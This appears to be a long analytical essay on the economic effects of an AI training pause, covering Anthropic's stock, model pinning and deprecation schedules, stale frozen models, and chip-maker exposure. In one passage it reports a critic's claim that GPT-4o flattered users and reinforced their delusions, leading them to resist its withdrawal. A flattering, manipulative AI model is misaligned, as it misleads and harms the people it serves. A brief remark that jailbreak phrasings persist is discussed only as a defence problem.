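The rise came after a steep fall. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on November 19, its first day of trading, and then settled at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the value at the offering at about $1.5 trillion, so the shares had dropped roughly an eighth below their offer price. The delay could not have caused this fall, because Anthropic had not yet announced it. Scripps News links to a story about a sell-off in AI stocks that had pushed the S&P 500 index into a correction, usually a fall of at least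 10 percent from its recent high. Anthropic's decline was probably due to both that sell-off and investors' second thoughts about a very high first-day price.

Based on the Scripps News figure, the one-day gain was between $180 billion and $205 billion, depending on whether $1.3 trillion was the value before or after the gain. That is two and a half to three times what Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter pace. Postponing a training run seems an implausible reason for a gain that large, and investors had other news to respond to.

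Over the weekend, insiders had passed on rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts thought them overblown, according to Nolan, but such rumors can raise a company's share price even if they are false. Shares that lose a third of their value in days also often recover part of the loss. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when the delay was already public, so investors either took hours to respond favorably to it or were responding to something else.

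Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, and Mynavi News connects the fall with that passage. If the connection is right, investors concluded from an essay about slowing AI down that existing models could already replace some commercial software. A training-only pause would not protect these companies, because the models that could replace their software would keep running.

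The rise counts against the simple prediction that investors flee a developer as soon as it pauses alone. Other news or hopes outweighed any harm they expected from the delay on the day. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, the largest sum in any initial public offering. If all of that money went to the company, the imagined Anthropic that pauses alone and loses a fifth of its revenue each quarter would run out of reserves after a little over three years instead of two. Investors might react very differently to a two-year pause, or to a pause by a developer with less cash.

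Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly when Amodei's September 12 essay appeared, so the essay offers no share-price comparison for the company. Estimates of its private value moved a great deal in the autumn, but the late-October fall followed a disclosure about its finances. The November delay gives little reason to expect chip makers to lose sales, since Anthropic still owes its suppliers the same payments and can use the chips for other work.

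### Does a leader gain from a slowdown?

Critics suspected Amodei's motives as soon as he called for a slower pace. Five days after the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. The criticism became blunter after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams let incumbents shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

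The charge that Anthropic wanted only to protect its position does not fit the delay well. A leading company benefits when everyone stops, because it keeps its lead. Anthropic delayed its own training while Google and OpenAI continued, and it postponed some launches that might have earned money immediately. If it had wanted only to protect its position, it would have called for a law and trained its next model in the meantime. It could still profit indirectly by attracting staff and customers who value caution. Amodei says he relies on this effect. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, so that those companies copy it.

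The charge fits the proposed law better. Risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators cost money, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for them more easily than a newcomer can. Hot Air also claims that people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic would control the supposedly independent bodies. The network of connections it cites doesn't prove control, but an evaluator funded by the company it evaluates would have a real conflict of interest. A law could exclude such evaluators and have the regulator, rather than the developer, choose who does the evaluating.

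Parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for an incumbent seeking protection, which would normally ask for one weak national rule and immunity for those who follow it. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and thezvi quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect AI companies from liability. The rules would also apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small company that builds products on existing models would not have to meet them.

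The effect on competition depends heavily on where lawmakers set the capability levels. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have models just above a level that requires strong safeguards, and a newcomer is a year behind. A rule that holds back the three until their safeguards improve lets the newcomer catch up. But if the newcomer then has to meet the same standard to pass the level, it needs a safety department like the ones the others have spent years building. The leaders would lose some of their lead over companies close behind them but keep their protection against those far behind.

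## Businesses that keep using older model versions

A bank that takes six months to approve a supplier will seldom run the newest model. Other businesses could upgrade immediately but choose not to. Both depend on continued access to existing models rather than on new ones, so a training-only pause should suit them. But they already regularly lose models they rely on, because developers withdraw old versions as they release new ones.

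### How pinning works

A program that sends requests to an AI model must specify which model to use. It can use a general name, which the supplier redirects whenever it recommends a newer model. Google redirected a general name for Flash, its line of fast, cheap models, in January 2026 and again in May, so programs using that name changed models twice without anyone editing them. A program can instead name a dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot labeled August 7, 2025. This is called a pinned version, and the customer gets the same model until the supplier shuts it down.

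Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed and that security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's answers. The answers can still vary, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. Customers used to reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's newest models reject any value but the default, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A firm that wants the most predictable output therefore has another reason to keep using an older model.

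### Why firms pin

An insurer might spend two months refining instructions that make a particular model sort claims into eleven categories. If it switched models, it would have to test everything again, because another model, even a more capable one, may respond differently to the same instructions.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems, and the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. Much of the drop came from formatting, because the June version tended to wrap its code in extra marks that a person would ignore but a computer would try to execute. GPT-4 had not necessarily become worse at programming, but a business that fed its answers straight into other software would have had a broken product.

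Changes in behavior after a model is replaced are hard to catch, and users tend to notice them first. According to a summary of Microsoft's migration advice on news.baeke.info (2026), a replacement model may write longer and more hedged summaries, drop fields from structured data or use tools in a different order, without causing a crash or a rise in recorded errors.

In regulated work, a new version can also require new paperwork. If a hospital checks a model against its own patient records, the check covers only the version tested. If an outside body approved the use based on that check, the hospital may have to go back to that body when the version changes. Public agencies can have less time for this than companies, since Microsoft's government clouds usually support only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when the next one arrives.

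Some customers keep an older version because they find that the alternatives don't work for their task. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer describes relying on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for one task in an app. The developer says the newer Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 percent of the time on the same simple task, and that Gemini 3.1 would cost too much. This is one person's account, and it concerns a preview, which suppliers advise against using in products. Google announced on March 10, 2026, that it would retire the preview, and shut it down three weeks later.

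### How long a pinned version lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and at least three months for specialized ones, but sometimes gives about two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) marks an old model as "Legacy" before retiring it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* tells customers to look up each model's terms, and the software blog Barking Iguana reports that the Legacy period for models launched since September 7, 2026 is either six months or 45 days.

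| Supplier | Minimum notice | What happens to requests after the end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for main models | They fail, unless the customer has bought dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| Google | Varies by model | For several recent models, a newer model answers them |
| Microsoft | 60-day reminder; date known from launch | Depends on a setting the customer chose |
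| Amazon | 6 months or 45 days for newer models | They fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement |

Some models have been retired more abruptly than the rules suggest. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would stop on January 14, three months later, although both appear to be main models, which should get six months' notice. OpenAI can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it lists none here. Google said on September 18 that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice". It deprecated two of them on November 2 and began sending their requests to newer models on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

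Model lifetimes vary widely. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months and the first GPT-5 about 16. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, ending on November 30. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks. Google released it on August 13 at an introductory price meant to run through December, then began sending its requests to a successor on October 8. Google's earlier release notes contain no warning. These figures do not prove that lifetimes are shrinking, because any recent model that has already ended must have been short-lived. Anthropic promises its current models about a year from release.

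A model's end date also depends on the seller. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement for October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Customers who had fine-tuned the model on Microsoft's cloud can keep using their copies until October 2027.

Keeping an older model can cost more. Amazon's cloud puts some older models into a period of extended access, during which the provider sets the price. According to Barking Iguana, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, costs $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Google charges half that for Gemini 4 Neon, its strong new programming model. A customer who pays double for the older and weaker model must value its stability or be unable to switch in time.

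### GPT-5.5, withdrawn from some customers and not others

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT, the business-oriented ChatGPT Work, and Codex on October 14. Developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface kept it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. By mid-November OpenAI had not scheduled a shutdown for them. Subscribers had perhaps a month's warning, since Jin (2026) reported the plan on September 17 in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*.

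OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.4 six weeks earlier. Its release notes, *Белешке о издању*, announced on July 31 that the model would leave Codex at the end of August for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. Customers had to update saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that used it. Companies that wanted to keep the old model could sign in with an API key and pay per token instead of a flat subscription.

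The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) argues that such forced moves raise costs, because newer models produce more "thinking" tokens before they answer. Google warned users of Gemini 4 Argon that the replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the same rates but may think longer on complex tasks, which can make each request slower and more expensive. Other upgrades have saved money. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the replacement it recommended for the small version of GPT-5.4, by 80 percent on July 30. The effect on a firm's bill depends on its tasks, so the firm can't know it without testing the new model.

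### What a migration costs

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare answers, speed and cost before they switch. Suppliers do not publish what this testing costs their customers, but a rough calculation shows what they spend the money on.

Suppose a firm has 40 sets of instructions with 200 test cases each, or 8,000 in all. At 1,000 output tokens per answer and Gemini 4 Carbon's price of $20 per million, one full run costs $160 in output tokens. If employees read a tenth of the answers at three minutes each, that takes 40 hours. Three rounds of adjusting and rereading would take 120 hours, or $7,200 at $60 an hour, which is fifteen times the $480 spent on output tokens.

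If a model lasts 14 months, like Sonnet 4.5, the firm would pay about $6,200 a year just to keep what it already had. A mid-sized firm would hardly notice the cost. A hospital that needed a clinical review of each change might pay many times as much, and a one-person company might drop the product.

Testing tools also change. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers to move to another tool because it planned to shut down its evaluation service on November 30. It planned to withdraw its system for storing reusable prompts on the same day. A customer could therefore have to rewrite part of a product even if the model stayed the same.

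### Upgrading by choice, by default or by force

Microsoft lets a customer set an ordinary deployment to upgrade whenever Microsoft picks a new default version, to upgrade only when the current version is retired, or never to upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working at that point. Customers on the first two settings soon appear in usage statistics as users of newer models, which can look like a preference for those models even though the upgrades were automatic.

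Businesses that use ChatGPT get the newest models by default. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, a workspace can switch on some older models, but only for a limited transition period. By contrast, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 7, says that customers of Amazon's cloud are not migrated automatically and must change their own code.

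An upgrade can even happen without the customer knowing. In the forum thread *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a Vercel customer suspected from his own tests that the Gemini 3 Pro he was paying for was a newer model. Vercel confirmed this. Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro, which many customers relied on, so Vercel had redirected their requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same price to keep their apps working. Most of those customers were probably better off than if their apps had failed, but this one had specifically wanted Gemini 3 Pro.

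Suppliers' retirement notices do not give each version's share of use, either overall or by sector. Two indirect signs suggest that older models remain a sizeable business. If models under six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a quarter, older ones earned up to $2.3 billion or $3.4 billion, depending on which quarter the figure describes. When Google restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing users in September 2026, fifteen months after the main 2.5 models were released, it said it needed the capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows" as well as new applications.

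Neither sign shows how many customers on the newest model wanted it. That number matters for the pause debate because customers who upgraded by default or because they had to may not depend on upgrades at all.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The strongest public evidence of attachment to an old model comes from individuals. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. It retired the model again on February 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build) then continued with newer models. But business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until April 3.

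OpenAI thus gave organizations seven more weeks than it gave the people who had protested. This makes commercial sense, since a company may have built a working process on a custom GPT. But many of the protesters had lost a conversational partner whose manner they liked, and a more capable model with a different manner did not replace it.

According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that training on human ratings had made GPT-4o especially prone to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because he believed GPT-4o had led its users to resist its withdrawal.

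Both readings could be true of different people, and the protests don't show how many people fit each one. They also don't show what share of users wanted to keep the older model, because people who are content with an upgrade do not organize.

The episode makes it harder to promise both to freeze models and to keep them safe. GPT-4o will keep its tendency to flatter unless the developer trains it out, which would remove what some users were trying to keep. A business that has tested its instructions on a model has a milder version of the same problem, since a fix that helps most customers can change the behavior it tested.

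### Would a pause keep old versions on sale?

Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. It acknowledges that this burdens users who must migrate and researchers who lose a model they were comparing with others. It says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, and it is keeping their weights in the meantime. A training-only pause would weaken the main reason for retirement, because a developer would have no new frontier models to make room for and could use chips freed from research to keep an old version running.

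A developer might still choose to stop serving an older version. Each version needs its own copies loaded on chips around the clock, and much of that hardware sits idle when the version has few users. The developer could save money by moving everyone to the model that is cheapest to run. A training-only pause would let developers keep serving released models, but none of the plans described earlier requires them to. The AI Futures Project's rule that all compute must serve customers would come closest to requiring it, since using otherwise idle chips for an unpopular version costs little extra. The Berkeley group's list of approved models could make developers less likely to keep older versions running.

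A pause would also begin with some retirements already scheduled. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and already sells the recommended replacement, so a halt to training would not help customers still using the old model. A pause would help them only if it also froze retirements.

Microsoft selects a successor 90 to 120 days before it retires a model, on the assumption that a better one will exist. If a universal pause began on December 1, 2026, even a model launched that day on an 18-month schedule would be due to retire in June 2028. If the pause were still in force then, every model on that schedule would be due to retire with nothing newer to replace it. Microsoft would no doubt change the schedule rather than close the service, but customers writing contracts now have no guarantee of that, which a law imposing a pause could easily provide.

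A firm that holds the parameters of an open-weight model can run the same version for as long as it has hardware, whatever the supplier decides. It has to do its own maintenance, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues might still require it to move its chips to a monitored facility.

### What goes stale in a frozen model

A frozen model's weights do not degrade, but the model falls behind as the world changes. The table shows four ways this happens and how a strict training-only pause would apply to the repairs.

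| What ages | Repair without training | Repair that needs training | Training allowed in a strict pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of events | Web search, databases, documents in the request | Pretraining on newer text | No, for a model at the frontier |
| Resistance to new misuse | Limits on accounts, rules about what tools may do | A new filter, or post-training the model to refuse | Filters usually; post-training disputed |
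| Fit with other software | New scaffolding and instructions | Fine-tuning on the new tools | Usually, if the run is small |
| Faults found after release | Instructions that steer around the fault | Post-training | Disputed |

An older model's knowledge is the easiest part of it to patch, although the hardest to renew. A model whose training data end in mid-2026 lacks the tax rates of 2028, but an accountant's software can include the current rates in every request. This is cheap if the supplier stores the repeated part. At Gemini 4 Carbon's prices, sending a 50,000-token tax manual costs 20 cents, and reusing a stored copy costs one cent. The patch works well for facts that someone has written down and that the software is set up to look up. It works less well for gradual changes in vocabulary, professional practice or common assumptions, because no single document contains them. Over a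 two-year pause, the loss would be small for most businesses. Over the decade that Holliday and his colleagues describe, a model might need corrections on nearly every topic.

Building up-to-date knowledge into a model's weights would mean pretraining a new model on newer text. The 2023 open letter would have allowed this for models no more capable than GPT-4. The treaty's ceiling would forbid it for today's leading models, even if the replacement were no more capable than the original. A pause that allowed these updates would need an exception for replacements of equal ability, and inspectors would have to judge in advance how capable a replacement would be, which developers themselves can't reliably do.

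A model's defenses weaken as attackers find ways around them. A phrasing that gets a model to help with a crime will still work next year unless the developer blocks it. Developers mostly respond with misuse classifiers. Training one takes little compute and adds nothing to the main model's abilities, so nearly any sensible pause would allow it, although the 100 percent rule, taken literally, would not. Retraining the main model to refuse uses the same methods as retraining it to be more capable, so regulators would find it harder to exempt. Even without a pause, Anthropic stops updating a model once it calls it "legacy", though it may keep selling it.

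Keeping an older model compatible with other software mostly takes ordinary programming. In September 2026, Google replaced the built-in tools of its Antigravity agent, renaming the tool that writes files and changing how the agent edits them, and gave some customers 18 days to adapt. A frozen model can usually use a new tool if the request describes it. Over the years, though, it would have to work with more programming languages, libraries and interfaces created after its training, and describing them would take up more of each request.

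Fine-tuning could help with several rows of the table where a pause plan allows it, but companies may not sell it. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 and will not let existing customers start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Even if a government permitted fine-tuning during a pause, a hospital using OpenAI's models might therefore be unable to buy it. Fine-tuned copies also stop working when the underlying model is retired.

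### How much value remains in today's models

Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much economic and capability growth the world would lose after one year, five years or longer if the weights of a model like GPT-6 Astra became public and frontier training stopped. In this scenario, people could still fine-tune the model each year with perhaps one hundredth of its original training compute, improve the surrounding software, run data centers more efficiently and reorganize companies around what AI can do. Guthmann does not estimate the loss.

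His fine-tuning allowance would permit more than it appears to. A hundred teams that each used one hundredth of the original run's computing power would together use as much as that run. They would not produce a new frontier model if each worked on its own specialty, but they might if they shared results. Efficiency gains would also let each team do more with the same computing power. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, one team's allowance would be equivalent to the original run in a little over four years.

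Google's 2026 release notes show some of what better software can add to models already on sale. Five weeks after releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google offered a preview of a tool that lets the model operate a computer. On September 1, it gave three existing models a new way to watch long videos, in which the model requests only the parts it needs instead of processing everything. Google says this uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens. A firm that searches hours of security footage might find that a job it couldn't afford before is now worth doing, without changing models.

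Some frozen models would miss some of these gains. Google's method for loading tool descriptions only when needed works with Gemini 3.6 and later, and its method for changing instructions mid-conversation works only with Gemini 4. The notes give no reason for these limits. If the newer models were trained to use these features, better software depends partly on better models, and the gains during a freeze would shrink sooner than the 2026 record suggests.

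A pause on training might help companies that are slow to adopt new models. A company that needs eight months to test a model and train its staff could not have finished with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, which was available there for less than six months. If the model remained available, the company could finish the work and benefit from it for years. Suppliers could also make this possible without a pause by keeping versions on sale for longer.

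Optimists and skeptics disagree most about the size of the remaining gains. In an online debate about pausing, one participant claimed that if basic AI ability stopped at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as firms adapted the technology to robots and other uses. He expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labor by 2030. His opponent was confident that they would not, with or without a pause, and pointed out that limits on chips would slow robotics because robots also need training, partly in computer simulations.

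The opponent's larger argument compared a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880. If AI can eventually substitute for most human labor, simple growth models predict that it would speed up growth tenfold or more, and a freeze would forgo nearly all of that increase. An economy growing at 2 percent a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country, is 10 percent larger after five years. At the optimist's 5 percent it is 28 percent larger, and at 20 percent, ten times the ordinary rate, it is about two and a half times its original size.

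So even if the optimist is right about frozen models, the economy would end up only about half as large as in the skeptic's world without a pause. If today's models could never have led to 20 percent growth, the loss from the pause would be far smaller. The 5 percent figure rests on little more than the participant's expectation about robots, and he acknowledged that expensive engineering problems remained, including how to train robots for particular kinds of work. The bookkeeping firm with the unreliable assistant faces the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. Better software might catch enough of the assistant's errors for the firm to drop the human checker, or fixing the last few might require a model that a pause would prevent anyone from building.

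## Chip makers, data centers and their lenders under a training freeze

A training-only pause could reduce chip makers' sales even if every existing AI service ran as before. It would free the chips that developers now use for training, and data-center operators could give those chips to customers before ordering new ones. A business that keeps using the same model needs chips to run it, but it may not need more of them next year. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, earns nearly all its revenue from new chips. Lenders also have money at stake in data centers that developers have only promised to fill.

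The losses to chip makers, data centers and their lenders would depend on how much computing power training uses and how fast use of existing models would grow without new ones.

### How much compute training takes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

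Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million, or 10 percent, of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute that year went to the final training runs of released models, which are the runs people usually have in mind when they talk about a pause. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, tests of ideas before a big run, and models that OpenAI never released. Pausing only the final runs would have freed about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute that year, while pausing the research as well would have freed about 74 percent.

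The $500 million figure is rough. For GPT-4.5, a very large model, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a total of $130 million, and the high ends give almost $1.2 billion. The inference figure is incomplete because it leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

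OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, which implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Half of that is more than four times what it spent on inference in 2024.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates from reports in The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which would put customers' share at about 40 percent. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Free use of Claude took up to 7 percent, and training,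 research and staff use of Claude took the remaining 66 percent or more. A training-only pause would probably free somewhat less than two-thirds of compute spending, since it might let staff keep using Claude.

Companies that sell hardware tend to give inference a larger share. The chip maker Positron AI puts it at two-thirds of AI workloads (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*), but Positron sells inference servers and benefits if buyers believe this. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had put inference at more than 40 percent of AI-related revenue. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), the interviewer states the 40 percent figure to Huang. By March 2026 Nvidia was telling customers that AI "was defined by training" and is now "defined by inference".

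Gartner, a research firm that doesn't sell chips, forecast in August 2026 that companies would spend $23.3 billion this year on renting AI-optimized cloud infrastructure for inference and $19.0 billion on renting it for training, according to ITmedia's *AIインフラ支出、ついに「推論」が「学習」を上回る*. Gartner expects inference to rise from 55 percent of this market to 59 percent in 2027. The market is narrow, though, since Nvidia alone sells more than twice its yearly total in data-center equipment in a single quarter.

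| Whose compute | Period | Share for training and research | What that share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 74% | Experiments, unreleased models and final runs |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | The same |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | Everything reported as training |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | Training, research and staff use of Claude |
| Renters of AI cloud infrastructure | 2026 forecast | 45% | Training in rented facilities |
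| Nvidia's customers | 2025 | Under 60% | Whatever is not inference |

Part of the disagreement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its practice attempts by running inference. A chip seller could reasonably count those chip-hours as inference, while the developer records them as research. A freeze on reinforcement learning would therefore free some chips that Nvidia may have sold "for inference". The developers' accounts are the better guide to how much computing capacity a freeze would free, though they cover only the companies that train most.

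### Why chip makers have more to lose than chip users

Suppose a data-center operator has 1,000 chips that last five years each, and its customers' use grows by half every year. It buys 500 chips to keep up with growth and 200 to replace worn-out ones, for a total of 700. If use stops growing but doesn't fall, the operator buys only the 200 replacements. Its business is unchanged, but the chip maker loses 71 percent of its orders. If use falls by a fifth, the operator can retire the 200 worn-out chips and buy nothing.

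*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far, measured by their ability to run agents, grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. By that measure, 78 percent of the capacity in mid-2026 was less than a year old. The chips' combined peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, which still means chip makers sold more computing power in that year than in all previous years together.

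A training freeze would not immediately reduce chip makers' revenue, because chips ordered beforehand would keep arriving unless buyers could cancel. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Deliveries of earlier orders would protect chip makers for a while but leave data center operators with even more idle hardware.

### How long customers would take to fill the idle chips

Suppose a freeze releases a share *t* of all compute. Customers use the remaining 1 − *t*, and their use multiplies by *g* each year. After *T* years they use (1 − *t*) × *g*^*T*. They fill every chip when this reaches 1, so

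*T* = ln(1/(1 − *t*)) / ln(*g*).

If the freeze releases half of all compute, customers take up that half in about 0.6 years when their use triples annually (*g* = 3) and in about 1.7 years when it grows by half annually (*g* = 1.5). Until then, operators do not need additional chips.

The table applies the formula to three versions of a freeze. Gartner's forecast implies a growth rate of 1.67 for inference spending from 2026 to 2027, and Anthropic's spending on serving customers grew at a rate of 2.3 in the year to the first half of 2026. The table's other two growth rates are illustrations.

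| Yearly growth in use | Only final runs stop (7% freed) | Half of compute freed | Two-thirds freed (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| 1.67 times | 2 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2.3 times | 1 month | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 times | 3 to 4 weeks | 8 months | 12 months |

A freeze on only the final training runs would hardly affect chip makers, and researchers would probably use the spare chips for other experiments, as they did at OpenAI in August. The AI Futures Project's rule, which gives all compute to outside customers, belongs in the right-hand columns.

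The formula assumes that no new chips arrive. If deliveries continue and the fleet grows by a factor of *s* each year, the denominator becomes ln(*g*/*s*). When half of compute is freed and each year use triples while the fleet doubles, customers take 1.7 years instead of 0.6 to fill the fleet. If the fleet grows as fast as use, they never fill it. Operators would then have a strong reason to cancel deliveries, which would hurt chip makers sooner.

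The formula also leaves out customers already waiting for compute. If customers wanted 50 percent more compute than they could get when the freeze began, they would take some of the idle chips immediately. With half of compute freed and use growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, all the idle chips would then be in use after about 9 months instead of 21.

Some of the chips freed by a freeze may be poorly suited to inference. By Epoch AI's calculation, one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips can serve as many agents as eight of its older H200s, because running an agent with a long history depends heavily on memory and on the speed of connections between chips. Suppose a developer serves customers on 100 GB300s and does research on 100 H200s. A freeze would free half its chips but increase its capacity for agents by only an eighth. If use grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the developer would want new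 chips after about three and a half months. That would benefit Nvidia but hurt whoever owns the H200s. If researchers had the newest chips instead, the developer would wait much longer before ordering more.

Epoch AI calculated its comparison for one demanding kind of work. In its test on the Kimi K3 model, GB300s achieved only about half the calculated throughput. The older chips would probably compare better on short requests, such as the dentist's letters.

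How fast use would grow without new models is the hardest thing to estimate, as it is for Anthropic's revenue. If growth dropped to 30 percent a year, customers would take 2.6 years to fill the half of computing capacity freed by the freeze.

### Would inference fill the gap?

The optimistic case starts from a shortage of computing capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could not meet all the demand for its cloud services in 2026 and expected the same in 2027, according to the Iranian state broadcaster's news site, IRIB News, which cited the technology site Datafloq. Microsoft's finance chief also said that demand exceeded capacity. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had.

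Huang made the case more broadly in August, arguing that AI now does useful work at a profit, so a company with more compute earns more (ITPro, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*). In March he had forecast $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027 and attributed the growth mainly to the shift from training to inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inflection point* (2026). If he is right, a training freeze would remove the slower-growing part of his business. He also has a strong interest in crediting inference, because a company that depended on a few laboratories' training budgets would look much riskier to investors.

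Developers could afford to sell the compute freed by a training freeze at low prices. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could cut prices sharply and still cover the cost of running the chips. Lower prices would attract work that is too expensive to automate today.

But keeping the chips busy is easier than earning enough to pay for them. If Anthropic gave customers all its compute instead of 27 percent of it, it could sell about 3.7 times as much service. Even if customers bought all of it, a price drop of more than 73 percent would leave revenue lower than before. Anthropic would then have no reason to order more chips, even with every existing one busy.

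Demand for training chips is also partly responsible for the shortage. Amazon reported $496 billion in unfulfilled cloud contracts, and Google reported $514 billion. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. If those totals include these commitments, Anthropic accounts for about 22 percent of each. Because Anthropic spends most of its compute on research, a universal freeze would remove some of the demand that Jassy says he cannot meet.

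Inference would probably use most existing chips within a year or two, because many customers are waiting and developers have a lot of room to cut prices. It is much less likely to support the sales growth that chip makers have planned for.

### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The company expects about $130 billion in the current quarter and has raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year, which starts in late January, from about 70 percent to 75 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

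To deliver that growth, Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the next fiscal year. That is about 74 percent more than Nvidia's current cost of sales, which is about $29 billion a quarter, or $117 billion a year. The increase almost exactly matches the growth Nvidia forecasts, so it has apparently already ordered most of the parts for sales it has yet to make.

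Libnanews' *Nvidia* points out that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are not customer orders and guarantee no revenue. Customers could stop buying while Nvidia still had to pay its suppliers. Sales are also concentrated, with three direct buyers making up about 36 percent of revenue in the quarter, although some of them assemble servers for other companies.

Even so, Nvidia could survive a severe fall in sales. If its revenue halved from the present pace, it would take in about $232 billion a year. After paying for all $203 billion of next year's components and about $44 billion in operating expenses, it would be roughly $15 billion short. It earned more than four times that in net income in the last quarter alone, and it could save money by suspending share purchases and dividends, which took $28.1 billion. It would also have a large stock of unsold parts.

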